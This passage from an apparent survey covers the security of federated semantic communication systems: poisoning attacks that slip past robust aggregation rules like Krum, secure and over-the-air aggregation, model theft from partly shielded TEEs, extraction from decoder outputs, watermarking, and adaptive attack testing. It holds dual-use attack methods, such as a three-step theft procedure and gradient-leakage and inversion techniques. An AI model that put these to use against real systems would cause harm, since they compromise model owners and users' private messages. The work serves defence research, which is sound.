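Krum is vulnerable for a related reason. Suppose honest updates vary independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights. The expected squared distance between two of them is $2d\sigma^2$. If an attacker sends the honest mean plus a shift of length $b$, its expected squared distance from an honest update is only about $d\sigma^2 + b^2$. The attacker's update therefore looks more typical than an honest one when $b < \sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. In a text system the size of DeepSC, with about two million weights, that allows a shift of length about $1{,}400\sigma$ in whatever direction does the most harm. Real updates are not independent across weights, so the actual limit differs,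 but large models clearly leave room for harmful updates to go undetected.

Later attacks search for the largest change that a defence will accept. In one version from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), the attacker picks a harmful direction and moves the malicious update along it until its distance from the farthest honest update equals the largest distance between any two honest updates. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules that does not require the malicious devices to collude.

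When attackers shift the model slightly in every round, the total shift can stay bounded because honest devices pull the model back. Suppose honest training closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the best value each round, while the attackers add 0.05 to it. The model settles 0.5 away from the best value, where the two effects balance. This is ten times the shift in a single round and may be enough for the attack to succeed.

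The server can limit attackers' influence by averaging each device's updates over time before comparing devices. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proposes a rule of this kind. If the errors in honest devices' updates are independent between rounds, averaging over 25 rounds cuts their spread to a fifth, while a steady malicious shift stays the same size and so stands out more. But this works only if the same devices keep returning, which cannot be expected of cars passing a roadside server.

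### A test with malicious vehicles

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks*, tested poisoning in a simulated federated semantic system. Vehicles jointly trained an encoder and decoder for small images over 20 rounds. The defence works as follows:

1. Before training, the server collects public images, generates artificial ones, or does both, to build an evaluation dataset that resembles the vehicles' own data.
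2. In each round, it applies each vehicle's update separately and measures how well the resulting model reconstructs the evaluation images.
3. It clusters the scores, excludes the suspicious updates, and gives the remaining ones more weight the better they score.

Some malicious vehicles sent noisy updates to damage the whole model (an untargeted attack), and others tried to make it misrepresent certain categories (a targeted attack). The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between original and reconstructed images, which is 1 for identical images.

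| Dataset and vehicles | Malicious vehicles | FedAvg, targeted | FedAvg, untargeted | With the defence, either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.810 | 0.564 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, 10 | 3 (30%) | 0.783 | 0.212 | 0.818 |
| MNIST, 10 | 5 (50%) | 0.758 | 0.117 | 0.813 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 2 (10%) | 0.787 | 0.630 | 0.791 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 6 (30%) | 0.770 | 0.423 | 0.790 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.752 | 0.289 | 0.787 |

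The defence works even when half the vehicles are malicious, which no rule based on a majority of the updates could guarantee. The evaluation dataset makes this possible, so it must be kept clean.

The defended scores are the same to three decimal places under both attacks. The simplest explanation is that the server excluded every malicious update in every round and trained on the same honest updates in both cases. If so, these attacks were easy to recognise. A more careful attacker could test an update on similar public images and weaken it until its score looked normal. Pan and colleagues do not report testing the defence against such an attacker or against a hidden trigger.

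As in the SemAdv tests, heavy damage to one class may barely change the average. With five malicious vehicles on MNIST, FedAvg's average SSIM was 0.055 below the defended system's. If all of that loss fell on one of the ten digits, that digit's SSIM would be about 0.55 lower.

In another simulation, ten vehicles trained a classifier for German traffic signs while two, three or four of them flipped labels. The defence gave each vehicle a trust score. Other vehicles set it tasks and checked a random share of the results, and it lost trust if they caught it doing poor work. Pan and colleagues report that this defence gave higher accuracy in all three cases than Krum, trust scores based on updates alone, or no trust management. However, Krum needs at least 11 devices to tolerate four malicious ones, so its guarantee did not apply with four malicious vehicles out of ten. Krum also uses only one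 vehicle's update per round, which puts it at a disadvantage even without an attack.

Random checks deter laziness better than sabotage. Suppose a vehicle gains $c$ by doing poor work, is checked with probability $p$, and loses trust worth $L$ if caught. Honest work is the better choice when $pL > c$. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, checking more than one task in ten is enough. An attacker who benefits from a wrong traffic-sign model has a much larger $c$, and may behave well until its vehicle is trusted to assess others.

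In *Semantic Communication Meets Heterogeneous Network* (2025), devices elect the node that combines their updates, based on trust, communication overhead and computing overhead. If a malicious device were elected, it could write the new model directly, and filtering the incoming updates would not help.

### Protecting the record and protecting the model

Many designs described as secure federated training protect privacy or updates in transit, but do not protect against poisoning. *A Secure and Efficient Distributed Semantic Communication System* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends DeepSC to networks of sensors and other small devices. A trusted centre issues each device with keys. The devices train locally and upload their results to a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. FedAvg then runs on the blockchain, and every device downloads the new model.

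This prevents an outsider from altering an update or sending a device a false model. But Zeng and colleagues assume that registered devices are "honest and curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn private information. This threat model does not cover a registered device that uploads a poisoned update, which the blockchain would record and FedAvg would include. Zeng and colleagues report no poisoning test and do not say how many devices took part. They say that the blockchain can run other federated algorithms, so an engineer could replace FedAvg with a robust rule. The ledger would then help to identify whoever sent a bad update.

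The system also reduces how much data the devices send. In most rounds, they train only a small network that produces eight vectors of background knowledge for the encoder and decoder. This network has 9,216 of the system's 2,031,888 weights. The devices update the other weights about once in 20 rounds, so on average they update 5.43% of all weights per round. A filter would have far fewer numbers to check in most rounds. However, the encoder and decoder use the knowledge vectors for every sentence, so poisoning this small network could affect every message.

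Privacy is also incomplete because, as described, every device keeps a copy of the ledger, so a curious device could study the others' updates. Zeng and colleagues add noise for differential privacy, which limits what an observer can infer about any one input, but they add it to transmitted messages, not to updates.

Updates can reveal training data through gradient leakage. The attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the victim's:

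$$\min_{x'} \|\nabla W(x') - \nabla W\|^2.$$

Meng and colleagues warn that these attacks may be easier in DeepJSCC because the known relationship between the source, the features and the reconstruction narrows the search. They also note that large batches, detailed images and complex models make the attacks harder, so the risk in realistic training is uncertain.

*CATFL* (2023) authenticates the devices that train a semantic system, which makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many devices. Robust aggregation rules depend on this protection because they assume that the number of malicious devices, $f$, is limited.

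| Protection | Keeps updates private | Limits poisoning by a registered device |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures or a blockchain | No | No, but it helps to trace the sender |
| Secure aggregation | Yes, from the server | No, and it hides the update from a filter |
| Clipping with added noise | Partly | Partly |
| Median, trimming or Krum | No | Yes, within each rule's assumptions |
| Training in protected hardware | Yes, while the data is in that hardware | Stops altered training, but not bad data |

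### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any of them. In a common design, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 10. A and B agree on 37, B and C on 58, and A and C on 12. They send:

- A: $0.9 + 37 - 12 = 25.9$
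- B: $1.0 - 37 + 58 = 22.0$
- C: $10 - 58 + 12 = -36.0$

The sum is still 11.9, but the server can no longer tell that C's update is ten times the size of the others. The median of the masked values, 22, is meaningless. *Dual Defense* explains that most anomaly detectors need unencrypted updates. It adds that current solutions often rely on two servers that must not collude or on three-party computation, which limits scale. It proposes a framework that protects privacy and mitigates poisoning without adding servers or other new roles. *PDSA-FL*, by Huang, Bi and colleagues, also combines secure aggregation with a defence against poisoning.

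A simpler compromise is to sum the updates in small groups and take a median of the group totals. With 100 devices in ten groups of ten, the server sees only the ten totals. But one malicious device can corrupt its group's total, and the median tolerates at most four corrupted totals. Because the malicious devices could all be in different groups, the method is guaranteed to tolerate only four of them, compared with 49 if the server could see every update.

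Meng and colleagues describe TrustFL, which runs random checks inside protected hardware to confirm that devices trained as instructed. This can catch a device that invents or enlarges its update, but a device that trains correctly on poisoned samples would pass.

Over-the-air aggregation hides individual updates without any cryptography. All devices transmit at once, and their radio signals add up in the channel:

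$$y = \sum_i h_i p_i \Delta_i + n.$$

Each device sets its transmit scaling $p_i$ to cancel its own channel gain $h_i$, so the receiver gets the sum of their updates directly, and 100 devices need no more radio time than one. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Secure and Private Over-the-air Federated Learning*, warn of significant security and privacy concerns and propose a framework for secure and private aggregation.

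A limit on transmit power is a poor substitute for clipping when channels differ. Every honest signal has to arrive at the strength that the weakest device can manage. If that device's channel gain is 0.1 and the attacker's is 1, the attacker's signal can arrive with ten times the amplitude and count as much as ten honest devices without exceeding the power limit. An unregistered device could also add to the sum by transmitting at the right moment. The receiver can't check signatures on individual updates after they have merged, so it has to verify the devices and their power some other way.

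The sum is also harder to monitor for attacks because it is usually distorted even without them. *Robust Aggregation in Over-the-Air Computation with Federated Learning* lists channel noise, uneven data and small local datasets among the causes of distorted updates.

### Honest devices with unusual data

Robust aggregation rules treat differences between updates as a sign of attack, but honest devices can also send different updates because their training data differ. Suppose three vehicles train on snow, tunnels and night scenes, and each changes a different weight, giving the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Averaging them gives one third in every position, so the model learns a little from each vehicle. The coordinate-wise median is zero in every position, so the model learns nothing even though all three vehicles are honest.

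Krum would reject a single update trained on snowy images because it lies far from the others. Pan and colleagues argue that scoring updates by their actual performance suits varied data better than comparing them with each other. That is reasonable if the evaluation images include snow. If they don't, an update that improves the model in snow but slightly worsens it in sunshine will look harmful. A server could keep separate evaluation sets for weather, place and type of camera, but an attacker could then claim to belong to the group with the least evaluation data.

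*Cross-Domain Federated Semantic Communication with Global Representation Alignment and Domain-Aware Aggregation* (2025) trains an image DeepJSCC system across devices whose data comes from different domains. It aligns the devices' representations and accounts for their domains when combining updates. Making honest updates more alike could help a poisoning filter, but a rule that protects rare domains might also protect an attacker posing as a device from one of them. Tests should therefore include both varied data and malicious devices, and report how many honest updates the filter rejects.

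Another option is to share less of the model. In *Federated Learning for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channels* (2026), the server averages the encoder's main layers, while each transmitter keeps its own final layer. A poisoned average cannot overwrite that layer, but it can change the features the layer receives, so the shared part still needs protection.

### Keeping encoders and decoders matched

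Combining models is harder in semantic communication because each encoder must work with a decoder on another device. Suppose an encoder multiplies a number by 2 before sending it, and the matching decoder multiplies it by 0.5. Another honest pair uses 0.5 and 2. Both pairs return the original number, but averaging them gives an encoder and a decoder that each multiply by 1.25, so the output is 56% too large. Starting every round from the same global model keeps the pairs more similar and usually prevents such an extreme mismatch.

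Robust aggregation rules can also leave the encoder and decoder mismatched. The median and trimmed mean treat every weight separately, so they can combine encoder weights from some devices with decoder weights from others. A filter that rejects a device's encoder update but accepts its decoder update also separates two parts that trained together. Krum avoids this by taking a complete update from one device. With the other rules, the server should test the resulting encoder and decoder together before releasing them.

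Devices also update at different times. Zeng and colleagues note that some lack the resources to train and others join late, so all of them need a way to fetch the latest model. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that models that keep learning can drift unevenly across devices until they no longer share the same meanings. Delaying one device's model download could cause the same problem, as delaying its download of a shared knowledge base can.

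Some parts of the model can be updated less often than others. *An Efficient Federated Learning Framework for Training Semantic Communication System* combined the channel encoder and decoder less often than the semantic parts, which cut the transmitted data by up to 25% with comparable results. The paper attributes this to the simple design of the channel networks, so the finding may not apply to larger ones. If each message carried a version number and the receiver kept a copy of the previous decoder, old and new encoders could work side by side during an update.

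### How many devices can an attacker control?

Tests with 30% or 50% malicious devices may be too pessimistic for large networks. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that an attacker is unlikely to control more than a tiny share of the devices in a production system, and that simple, low-overhead defences work well against so few.

If an attacker controls 100 of the million phones in a network and the server picks 1,000 at random for each round, about one round in ten will include a malicious phone. With clipping, that phone contributes at most a thousandth of $C$ to the average. Attacks that stay within the normal spread of honest updates also become much weaker. With one malicious device in 100, the attacker needs 50 of the 99 honest updates to lie further out than its own in the direction it chose, so it can shift its update by practically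 nothing.

When a roadside server trains with ten cars, one malicious car makes up 10% of the group and may take part in every round. Attackers can also gain many devices at once by exploiting a flaw in one manufacturer's software, or by registering fake devices where registration is easy. For a large, well-authenticated network, clipping is a sensible default, and stricter rules may do more harm by discarding honest data than they prevent. For a small group of vehicles, the server needs trusted evaluation data and tests with at least one malicious vehicle. Krum needs at least five vehicles to tolerate one attacker.

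## Preventing and tracing theft of the model

A semantic decoder has to run at the receiver, so its owner must put a copy on every phone, car or sensor that will use it. Encoders and decoders also have to match, so a million devices may hold the same weights, and a leak from any one of them exposes the rest.

A thief can copy the weights from a device, intercept them on their way to a device, or train a substitute on the model's outputs (model extraction). Guo and colleagues add that authorised users can resell a shared model unnoticed. Each protection covers only some of these types of theft.

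| Protection | Copying from a device | Interception | Extraction from answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, apart from side channels | No | No | Slower decoding |
| Encrypted, signed distribution | No | Yes | No | Managing keys |
| Query limits and monitoring | No | No | Partly, if the owner sees the queries | False alarms, stored user data |
| Less informative outputs | No | No | Slows it | Worse pictures for honest users |
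| Watermarks and fingerprints | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards | Evidence, if the mark carries over to the substitute | Some quality |

### What a thief can do with the model

An attacker who steals a copy of the model can use its gradients for white-box attacks. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, these attacks did far more damage to an undefended Transformer than perturbations built on a different network.

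A copy also lets an eavesdropper read other people's messages. With the decoder, they simply run it on the signal they intercept. With the encoder $E$, they can search for the picture whose features best match the intercepted signal $y$:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s'} \|E(s') - y\|^2.$$

In a model inversion attack, an eavesdropper tries to reconstruct the private data being sent. *The Model Inversion Eavesdropping Attack in Semantic Communication Systems* (2023) tested white-box and black-box inversion on a DeepJSCC system sending face photographs, at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers* (2025), by Tang, Chen and colleagues, added generative models to help with the reconstruction. According to *DeepGuard*, earlier attacks assumed that the eavesdropper had the target's training data, even in the black-box case, which may be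 unrealistic.

Researchers disagree about how exposed semantic links are. Guo and colleagues consider them harder to eavesdrop on than conventional links, because the eavesdropper lacks the matching decoder and shared knowledge. *DeepGuard* calls DeepJSCC inherently more susceptible. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) explains that the transmitted signal stays correlated with the source, so quality falls gradually in a poor channel, but information also leaks to anyone listening. Even if Guo and colleagues are right, semantic links lose this advantage once someone steals the model.

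Secret weights are therefore a poor substitute for a secret key. An operator can replace a leaked key by sending 32 bytes to one user, but to replace a leaked text model the size of DeepSC, it must send about two million weights, or 8 MB, to every device.

### Shielding the model on the device

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates its code and memory from the rest of the device. Many phones have one, such as ARM's TrustZone. Someone who controls the phone's operating system cannot directly read model weights inside the TEE. However, *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network in a TEE can take up to 50 times as long, because the TEE cannot use the graphics processor (GPU).

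Engineers often compromise by keeping part of the network in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues attacked five such designs as follows:

1. Download a public pre-trained network with the same architecture as the target.
2. Copy the target's exposed weights into it.
3. Send the target a few queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training samples, and train the copy on the answers.

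The targets were ordinary image classifiers. The table gives the stolen copy's accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, and its average accuracy relative to complete shielding across 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| Kept in the TEE | Stolen copy's accuracy | Average, relative to complete shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | 70.11% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | 78.01% | 4.03 |
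| Largest 1% of weights | 74.84% | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of layers | 79.28% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 78.51% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | 10.90% | 1.23 |
| Everything | 15.41% | 1.00 |

The five partial designs were hardly better than no protection. One disguised its exposed weights, but the attacker recovered 95% of them. The designs fail because private training changes weights throughout the network, so the part left outside the TEE still contains some of what the owner wants to protect.

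Zhang, Gong and colleagues propose TEESlice, which splits the network before training. A public pre-trained network runs on the GPU with its weights unchanged, and the owner trains only small additional slices, which stay in the TEE. The exposed weights were therefore never trained on the private data. MirrorNet, described in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), also runs a main network outside the TEE and corrects its intermediate results with a smaller network inside.

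In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) split the network after training but choose the shielded weights more carefully. They score each block of weights by its contribution to training and by how far it shifts the network's attention from that of the public version. They then simulate theft and shield enough blocks to keep the stolen copy's accuracy within about one percentage point of what it would be under complete shielding. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights was enough, whereas shielding the last four layers, with over 85% of the weights, was not. On a phone-class development board with enlarged secure memory, each picture took 0.124 seconds, compared with 0.299 under complete shielding.

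TEESlice has the stronger security argument, because TensorShield chooses which weights to protect based on an attack the owner simulates, and a better attack might extract more from the other 92%. TensorShield is also barely fast enough for communication, since at 0.124 seconds a picture a receiver could decode only eight frames a second, far fewer than ordinary video uses.

The delay depends on how much of the arithmetic the TEE does, so the share of weights it holds is a poor guide. Zhang, Gong and colleagues cite a TEE as being about 30 times slower than a GPU. At that speed, if the TEE does a share $p$ of the arithmetic, the total time is about $1 + 29p$ times that of the GPU alone, excluding transfers between the two. With $p = 0.08$, decoding takes 3.3 times as long.

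Encrypting what goes to the GPU does not necessarily protect the weights either. In Slalom, a design described in *Amulet* (2025), the TEE adds a random mask $r$ to the features $a$ before a linear layer and removes its effect afterwards:

$$W(a + r) - Wr = Wa.$$

This hides the features, and so the message, from the GPU. But the GPU needs the weights $W$ to do the multiplication, so a thief can copy them.

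For a small text decoder like DeepSC's, an engineer should first try shielding the whole network. Partial shielding matters more as semantic systems adopt large pre-trained models. Owners often adapt these models by training small added layers called adapters, and *AegisGuard* shields only the adapters that would help a thief most. Copies stolen from the models it protected reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with complete shielding, while inference took only a third to a half as long. Newer processors can protect larger workloads, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) says that limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators still limit their use.

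Side channels, such as timing, power use and memory access patterns, can reveal what happens inside a TEE. Zhang, Gong and colleagues exclude them, as do Sun and colleagues. This exclusion matters more for a shared decoder than for a secret unique to one phone, because a thief who extracts the weights from one phone has the weights used on all the others. A thief who owns the phone can take measurements for months. Making the decoder's timing and memory access independent of its data closes some of these channels but slows the decoder further.

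### The Beihang design

*Balancing Security and Efficiency in GAI-Driven Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) protects systems built on generative models with a TEE, which secures the model while it runs, and learned encryption based on adversarial cryptography, which secures the features on the wireless channel. In tests, resistance to model stealing was close to the black-box level, and eavesdroppers' BLEU scores stayed below 0.1 across a range of SNRs. The team is led from Beihang University and includes several of the engineers who developed the blockchain system by Zeng and colleagues.

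Adversarial cryptography trains the sender and receiver against a simulated eavesdropper. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the eavesdropper sees only the signal. A typical loss for the legitimate pair is

$$L = L_{\text{receiver}} - \lambda L_{\text{eavesdropper}},$$

which rewards them when the receiver recovers the message and the eavesdropper does not. The eavesdropper trains at the same time to lower its own loss. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels with Learnable Differential Privacy* (2025) describes an earlier system of this kind, in which a neural network processes the message and the key together.

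If the TEE fails, the key should still protect the messages, so the most informative test would give the eavesdropper the stolen decoder but not the key. It should also let the eavesdropper keep training after the sender and receiver have stopped, because a sender and receiver that defeat one simulated eavesdropper may not defeat a better one. A newly trained network has not been through the years of public attack that a standard cipher has withstood.

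A BLEU score below 0.1 also does not prove that the eavesdropper learned nothing, because a short paraphrase with the same meaning can score zero. Names, places and numbers can matter more than the rest of a sentence, so a test should count how many of them the eavesdropper recovers.

The black-box level is also a weak standard. In the classifier tests above, it meant a thief who saw only labels and sent fewer than 500 queries on CIFAR-100. Its value for a semantic system depends on how many queries the thief can make and how much each answer reveals. The TEE's practical value depends on how much of the model it holds and how much delay it adds, and for classifiers both varied widely with the network and the dataset.

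Ordinary encryption is the better choice when a system sends its features as bits. Guo and colleagues describe a semantic system that uses the standard ciphers RSA and AES and cuts an eavesdropper's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the same as guessing. Standard ciphers need exact bits, so learned encryption is mainly of interest for analogue DeepJSCC symbols. It also has drawbacks, and Guo and colleagues list poor scalability, complicated key management and long processing delays among the limits of one adversarially trained system. Narimani Kenari, Cordeschi and Grieco say that existing defences against inversion require too much computation or lose too much information for applications that need speed.

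### Protecting the model in transit

Meng and colleagues treat model transfer as a separate stage in a semantic system's life cycle and warn that attackers can forge slices of a model or make them unavailable. A forged decoder can do more harm than a stolen one, so the transfer has to protect the model's integrity as well as its secrecy.

The standard procedure is cheap:

1. The owner encrypts the model once with a random key.
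2. The owner signs a list containing a hash of every slice and the version number.
3. Each device proves its identity and receives the random key, encrypted so that only that device can open it.
4. The device checks the signature, hashes and version before it loads the model.

The version check prevents an attacker from passing off an old model as the latest or combining slices from two versions. For an 8 MB model, the signature and encrypted key add well under 0.1% to the size. Managing keys for every device, including lost or sold ones, is a greater burden. Devices also need another source for missing slices, because encryption does not stop an attacker from blocking a download.

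If a phone decrypts the model into ordinary memory, its owner can copy it from there. The phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) should therefore hold the decryption key and decrypt the model internally. Sun and colleagues assume secure delivery of this kind. The blockchain used by Zeng and colleagues protects the model from tampering, but every registered device still receives a working copy.

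Frequent updates could make stolen copies outdated. In the system by Zeng and colleagues, most updates change only the small knowledge network, about 37 KB of weights, so sending them would take little bandwidth. But a thief with a recent copy would need to relearn only those weights, and a few recorded messages might be enough.

### Extraction from answers

A class label says little about the network that produced it, but a reconstruction contains thousands of values. Suppose a decoder turns 40 received numbers into 784 pixels, as in the MNIST system by Sagduyu and colleagues, and suppose for simplicity that it is linear:

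$$f(y) = Ay + b.$$

Consider a linear decoder that computes $Ax + b$, with 40 inputs and 784 outputs. A thief who sees the full outputs can send all zeros to get $b$, then set one input at a time to 1 and subtract $b$ to get each column of $A$. This recovers all 32,144 parameters in 41 noise-free queries. If each query returned only a label for one of ten digits, it would reveal at most 3.3 bits, so learning that many 32-bit values would take at least 310,000 queries. Real decoders are not linear, and a useful copy need not be exact. But many neural networks are linear within small regions, so full outputs still help a thief considerably.

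A thief can also use the radio link to copy the model. Someone who owns a transmitter can feed it pictures and record the symbols it sends, which gives them training data for a copy of the encoder. They can also transmit symbols of their choice to their own receiver and save the pictures it displays. Channel noise makes each output less exact, but the thief can repeat a query and average the results. A TEE doesn't prevent any of this, because the device is operating normally.

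A stolen model is valuable to a thief because it works with devices already in use and has learned from the owner's private data. Its general ability to reconstruct pictures is less useful, since anyone can train a new encoder and decoder on public photographs, using each photograph as its own target.

#### Limiting and monitoring queries

An owner can limit or monitor queries only if it sees them. It can see queries sent to a server, such as the roadside server that Kang and colleagues simulated, which returned the features of any picture. A decoder on a phone runs without contacting the owner, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) would have to count the queries.

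According to Zhang, Gong and colleagues, stealing a classifier through its labels usually takes tens of thousands of queries. A video decoder running at 30 frames a second answers 50,000 queries in 28 minutes, so any query limit low enough to stop a thief would also stop honest users. Limits are more useful for text. If each account is limited to 1,000 sentences a day, collecting 50,000 answers takes 50 days with one account, but half a day with 100 accounts. Tying each account to a physical device, using a key held in the device's trusted execution environment (TEE), would make the thief buy 100 devices.

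Monitoring looks for suspicious sequences of queries. Guo and colleagues describe a detector that stores past queries and measures the average distance from each new query $q$ to its $k$ nearest stored neighbours:

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(q)} \|q - q_j\|.$$

The detector raises an alarm when the distance between queries is small. It works against black-box adversarial attacks, in which the attacker sends many slightly different versions of one picture. It is poorly suited to catching model thieves, who learn more from varied pictures, and consecutive video frames would set it off constantly. An attacker can also hide the pattern by splitting the queries between accounts, unless the owner compares every account's history, which means storing information about customers' messages.

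#### Returning less information

A receiver that only classifies pictures can return the label and withhold the confidence score. Zhang, Gong and colleagues found that all 24 popular phone apps they checked already do this. A text decoder can return the chosen words without the probabilities of the alternatives. Neither measure makes the answer worse for an ordinary user, but an application that requests retransmission when confidence is low would have to run that check inside the TEE.

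The owner of a picture decoder can withhold less, because users need the picture itself. Suppose the link normally has a PSNR of 30 dB and the owner rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels. The rounding adds a mean squared error of about 0.00037 to the existing 0.001, so PSNR falls to 28.6 dB. Every honest user gets a worse picture, while a thief who trains on thousands of outputs can average out much of the rounding error. Deliberately degrading the output is therefore not worthwhile for reconstruction, unless the owner can limit it to accounts already under suspicion.

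### Proving ownership afterwards

A watermark is a secret mark that an owner puts into a model or its outputs. A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the model already has, such as unusual errors on certain inputs, so it does not reduce the model's quality. In a dispute, the owner checks whether the suspect model has the same mark or makes the same errors.

A common way to watermark a classifier is to train it to give preset answers to secret inputs. If there are 20 such inputs and ten equally likely answers, an unrelated model has about a seven-in-a-million chance of matching at least half of the preset answers. The owner therefore has good evidence of theft even if the thief has removed half of them.

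This kind of watermark is a backdoor planted by the owner, so the methods described earlier for removing backdoors, such as fine-pruning, may also remove the watermark. A careful buyer may mistake it for an attack. The preset answers should be harmless, since anyone who discovers the secret inputs can trigger them.

Guo and colleagues report that an early method of watermarking neural networks failed for substitute models. A substitute trained on ordinary queries may never see the secret inputs, so it may not learn the mark. A later method adds an invisible mark to every output picture, so that a substitute trained on those pictures learns to reproduce it. The owner could detect this mark in substitutes at a high rate, but the method was weak against preprocessing, in which a thief might, for example, blur or compress the pictures before training on them.

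It also does not resist ambiguity attacks, in which a thief produces a second mark and claims to be the original owner. Registering a dated hash of the secret mark before releasing the model would help settle the dispute. A blockchain could hold that record, but any trusted timestamp would work.

Output marks suit semantic decoders because the decoder adds them after the channel, where radio noise cannot damage them. However, they lower picture quality. For example, a mark that adds a mean squared error of 0.0001 reduces a 30 dB picture to 29.6 dB. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) notes that embedding more information limits image quality further. The owner should also check that the mark does not mislead any classifier that reads the pictures.

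Watermarks are useful mainly against resale of a stolen model. The owner cannot use them to detect a thief who uses the copy privately to design attacks or read intercepted messages, because the owner never sees the copy or its output.

To trace a leak to a particular device, the owner has to give each device's copy of the model a different mark. With a million devices, each mark needs at least 20 bits, and more if it has to survive damage. Two thieves could average the weights of their copies to blur both marks. Federated training can do the same by accident when it averages updates from marked models and sends everyone the result, so the owner would have to mark each device's copy again after every update.

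## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Anyone who steals or buys a semantic decoder can study its defences for as long as they like. Defensive distillation and ten learned detectors held up in their original tests, then failed when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks around them. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. The procedure has six steps:

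1. Fix what the attacker knows, what they can reach and how much power they have.
2. Measure the defended and undefended systems on clean messages.
3. Run standard attacks until more computation stops helping.
4. Build an adaptive attack on the complete defended system.
5. Repeat the attacks over a range of SNRs, types of fading and budgets.
6. Report the worst result in each condition, with its spread over several training runs.

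### Fixing the attacker and the baseline

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what an attacker might know: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, and the random choices the system makes when it runs. They say any compelling test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the system. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

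Tests of an adaptive system need to state carefully what the attacker can see. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) describes a system that a controller adjusts as conditions change. The attacker can alter the source, the radio signal or both. They know the networks, the current channel and the controller's current choice, but not the controller's internal state or future choices. The test is only partly adaptive because it leaves out an attacker who steers the controller towards a weaker setting before attacking.

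On a radio link, the power limit should apply to the attacker's transmitter, because fading changes the power that reaches the receiver. Fallahreyhani and colleagues keep transmitted and received power separate. Suppose the attacker's average received power is a tenth of the signal's (a nominal PSR of −10 dB) and both pass through independent Rayleigh channels. The attack then arrives at least as strong as the signal in one message out of 11. A test that fixes the received PSR at −10 dB would miss those messages.

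The two systems should also use the same bandwidth, transmit power and training SNRs. Fallahreyhani and colleagues' design has two encoders, each with half the channel uses, so it sends no more symbols than the single-encoder systems it is compared with.

### Running attacks until they stop improving

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had come with adaptive tests, and all 13 failed against better ones. One of them trained several image classifiers to disagree about the wrong answers, so that no single perturbation would fool them all. It reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. Tramèr and colleagues mostly just ran the attack properly:

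| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starting points | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

A tester can tell that PGD has converged when adding steps makes no difference, as happened here beyond 250 steps. The original test had used several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, which usually fail together. Step size needs the same care. In *Where to Defend?*, each PGD step was larger than the whole budget.

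### Hidden gradients

Running an attack for more steps does not help when the gradient it follows is useless. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can hide its gradients while leaving the model vulnerable.

| Type | Likely source in a semantic system | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered: the gradient is missing or wrong | Codebook lookup, rounding to bits | Run the step normally, but use the slope of a smooth substitute |
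| Stochastic: it changes from run to run | Random masks, added noise, the channel | Average it over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding: it shrinks or grows through a long calculation | A diffusion cleaner with many steps | Use a substitute slope, or search only among inputs the cleaner leaves alone |

Rounding shows how the first remedy works. A quantiser that rounds 0.37 to 0.4 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker rounds as usual when computing the output but treats the slope as 1 when computing the gradient. For a shared codebook like the one Hu and colleagues use, a tester should also try a weighted average of nearby codebook vectors, and an attack that uses only queries.

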